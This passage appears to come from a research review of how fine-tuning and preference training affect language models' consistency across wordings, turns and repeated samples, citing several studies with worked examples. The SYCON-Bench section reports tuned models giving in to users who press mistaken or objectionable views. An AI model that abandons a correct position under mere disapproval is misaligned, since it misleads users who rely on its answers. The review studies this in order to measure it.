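This runs from 0.5 to 1, and they rescale it to run from 0 to 100. Suppose a model gets one question right in 12 of the 15 wordings and another right in 3. If it has just answered correctly, there is a 0.8 chance that the question was the first one, so the chance that it answers the same question correctly again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The chance of a second failure after a failure is also 0.68, which rescales to a stability of 36 out of 100.

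Shaped-up models were more stable across wordings than raw ones, but were still unstable in places at every level of difficulty. The raw GPT-3 and Llama models could do some of the easy tasks, but only with certain wordings. The measure misses changes from one wrong answer to another. A model that answers "sixty days" to one wording and "ninety days" to another counts as stable if both answers are wrong.

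The study can't isolate the effect of training on human feedback, although it is often taken as evidence against it. The six shaped-up BLOOM models were fine-tuned on many tasks but never trained on preferences, and the researchers report that their observations also apply to this family. So supervised training alone can replace avoidance with wrong answers, and can also make a model more stable. Only the three matched Llama 2 pairs involve RLHF, which was combined with SFT and safety training.

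Zhou and colleagues published dozens of what they call anecdotal examples of the same problems in four newer models: OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The examples show that the problems still occurred in late 2024, but not how common they were. All four models have since been superseded.

### Questions without a correct answer

Tuning seems to have made models less consistent on matters of opinion. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. It compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages.

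Their measure, a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, shows how far the probabilities a model gives to each answer spread around a common centre. Zero means the probabilities never change. With two possible answers, a complete reversal scores about 0.46. The table shows inconsistency across related questions on American topics.

| Who answered | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
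|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The tuned model was about 60% more inconsistent than the base model on average, but the average hides a wide spread. On women's rights, the tuned model was perfectly consistent and the base model wasn't. On euthanasia, the tuned model scored about 0.4, close to a complete reversal. Some of this may be reasonable, since a person can oppose euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal. Paraphrases are a stricter test because the meaning stays the same. Here too the tuned models were less consistent than their base models, except for Llama 3. (The paper's text is muddled on this exception, but the caption of its figure is clear.)

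Part of the base models' advantage may come from the measure, which is lower when a model's probabilities stay near 50%. If a base model gives "yes" a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another, the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which runs from 0 to 1, is only 0.03. If a tuned model gives 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.47. The most likely answer flips in both cases, so a user who always received the most likely answer would see the same inconsistency from both models. The comparison with people has a similar problem, because each person's answer counted as a full yes or no.

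Moore and colleagues don't determine the cause, partly because the developers hadn't published the fine-tuning data. Their comparison also doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training.

### Prompt sensitivity before and after tuning

The *Nature* study found that tuned models were more stable across wordings, but several later comparisons suggest the opposite. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), researchers reworded questions for the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The rewording consistently accounted for a larger share of the variance in the chat model's answers. They suggest that post-training may cause overfitting in a model that previously generalised well from words to meanings.

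But like the intention share, the wording share can grow just because repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. The researchers mention that RLHF can collapse a model's range of outputs, so comparing the wording variances would be more informative than comparing the shares.

SFT alone may make a model more sensitive to how a prompt is written. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) measures how much a model reacts to spelling errors, rewording and format changes that leave the intention intact. Models tuned with the standard loss had the lowest sensitivity in only one of 15 combinations of model and dataset. They were often more sensitive than their own base model, and Llama 3 8B was more sensitive with every dataset. Giving less weight to the tokens of the example replies reduced the sensitivity. Perhaps the standard loss ties a reply too closely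 to the exact words of its prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning makes models less sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that it raises average scores but leaves prompt sensitivity largely intact. The paper cites a test in which the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and about 45 points more with the best. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites a study that associates supervised fine-tuning with lower sensitivity, but argues that most such analyses compare different models instead of measuring one model before and after a given round of training.

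Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies got answers from base models. In the *Nature* study, base models had to write an answer to an instruction, and with many wordings they didn't. Tuning fixes that, so stability rises. Moore and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer options directly, so a base model's difficulty in writing a usable answer mattered much less. Tuning may well make models both better at recognising a request in unfamiliar words and more easily swayed by wording once they have recognised it.

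There is still very little evidence about preference training specifically, because none of these comparisons is between a model's SFT checkpoint and its DPO checkpoint.

### Across turns

In a conversation, a consistent model should change its answer when the user supplies a correction or new facts, but keep it when the user only expresses disapproval.

*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on problems they solved over several turns by running code and receiving feedback from GPT-4, which played the user. SFT and RLHF generally made models worse at this, and models that did better in a single turn didn't necessarily do better over several. Training on single replies might explain this, since it teaches a model to finish the task at once and gives it no practice in using feedback. But the RLHF models were the chat versions of Llama 2, which had also been through SFT, so we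 can't tell whether preference training caused the decline.

*SYCON-Bench* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tests the second ability. A simulated user keeps pressing a mistaken or objectionable view, and the benchmark records how soon the model gives in and how often it changes its position. Alignment tuning made models more likely to give in, while larger models and models trained to reason resisted better. But "alignment tuning" includes SFT as well as preference training, and the checkpoint studies of sycophancy attribute much of the problem to SFT.

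Repeated objections matter because even a small chance of giving way adds up. If a model has a 10% chance of giving way each time the user objects, it will pass a test with one objection 90% of the time. Over five objections, the chance that it gives way at least once is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. Neither benchmark is enough alone, because a model that ignored everything the user said would do very well under pressure, and one that accepted everything would make good use of corrections, provided that they were all correct. A fair test would mix sound and unsound objections and check whether the model responds to them differently.

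### Across samples

Running the same prompt twice is the simplest consistency test, and current models can fail it badly. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models for automating medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another. A benchmark that ran each model only once could have ranked these inconsistent models among the best.

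Preference training should help with this kind of consistency, since it tends to narrow the range of a model's replies. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models but produced less varied output. On some measures, their replies to different prompts also became more alike. This is more worrying than reduced variety in replies to a single prompt, because replies should differ when users want different things.

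Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to four methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, starting each from the same SFT version of LLaMA 7B. Besides PPO and DPO, they tested KTO, which learns from replies marked individually as desirable or undesirable, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss. Each model wrote 16 replies to every prompt, and the researchers averaged three measures of the replies' variety, based on similarity of meaning, whether one reply implies another, and repeated sequences of words.

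The methods' average scores barely differed, but on similarity of meaning alone, all of them except ORPO produced less varied replies than the SFT model. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the differences were small because their model had been trained only to follow instructions. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.1 to 1 restored much of the variety without reducing factual accuracy, though the replies became less concise. Developers can therefore change this kind of consistency without more training.

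In some model families, tuned models seem less brittle than base models on mathematics when something pushes them off their usual path, despite their narrower output. In *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026), researchers blocked the tokens a model preferred and measured the share of previously solved problems it could still solve. With the mildest blocking, the share was 15% for the base version of OLMo 2 7B and 45% for the tuned version, and it rose from 25% to 90% in Gemma 3 12B. Llama 3.1 8B showed essentially no difference, and on factual questions the gap was small in every family. The tuned models could evidently reach the same answer by a route they wouldn't normally take.

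None of these experiments reworded the user's request, and agreement between repeated replies to one wording doesn't imply agreement between wordings. Suppose a user gives an SFT model a contract and asks, "Can you shorten this?" The model replies with a summary 60% of the time and a shorter contract 40% of the time. For "Could you make this shorter?", the figures are reversed. If further training makes the more common reply to each wording appear 88% of the time, replies to the same wording will agree more often, but replies to different wordings will agree less often.

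| Stage | Two replies to one wording match | Replies to the two wordings match |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 52% | 48% |
| After | 79% | 21% |

A developer who ran one prompt repeatedly would measure a clear improvement, even though a user who rephrased the request would get the other kind of document about four times in five.

If the model had initially chosen the summary 60% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other, the same sharpening would instead have raised agreement between the wordings from 54% to 87%. Such differences in starting preferences could explain why Moore and colleagues' tuned models were much more consistent on some topics than on others. If judges preferred the summary however the user worded the request, preference training would push the model towards it under both wordings. The model would then consistently give a summary across samples and wordings, even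 to users who needed a contract to sign.
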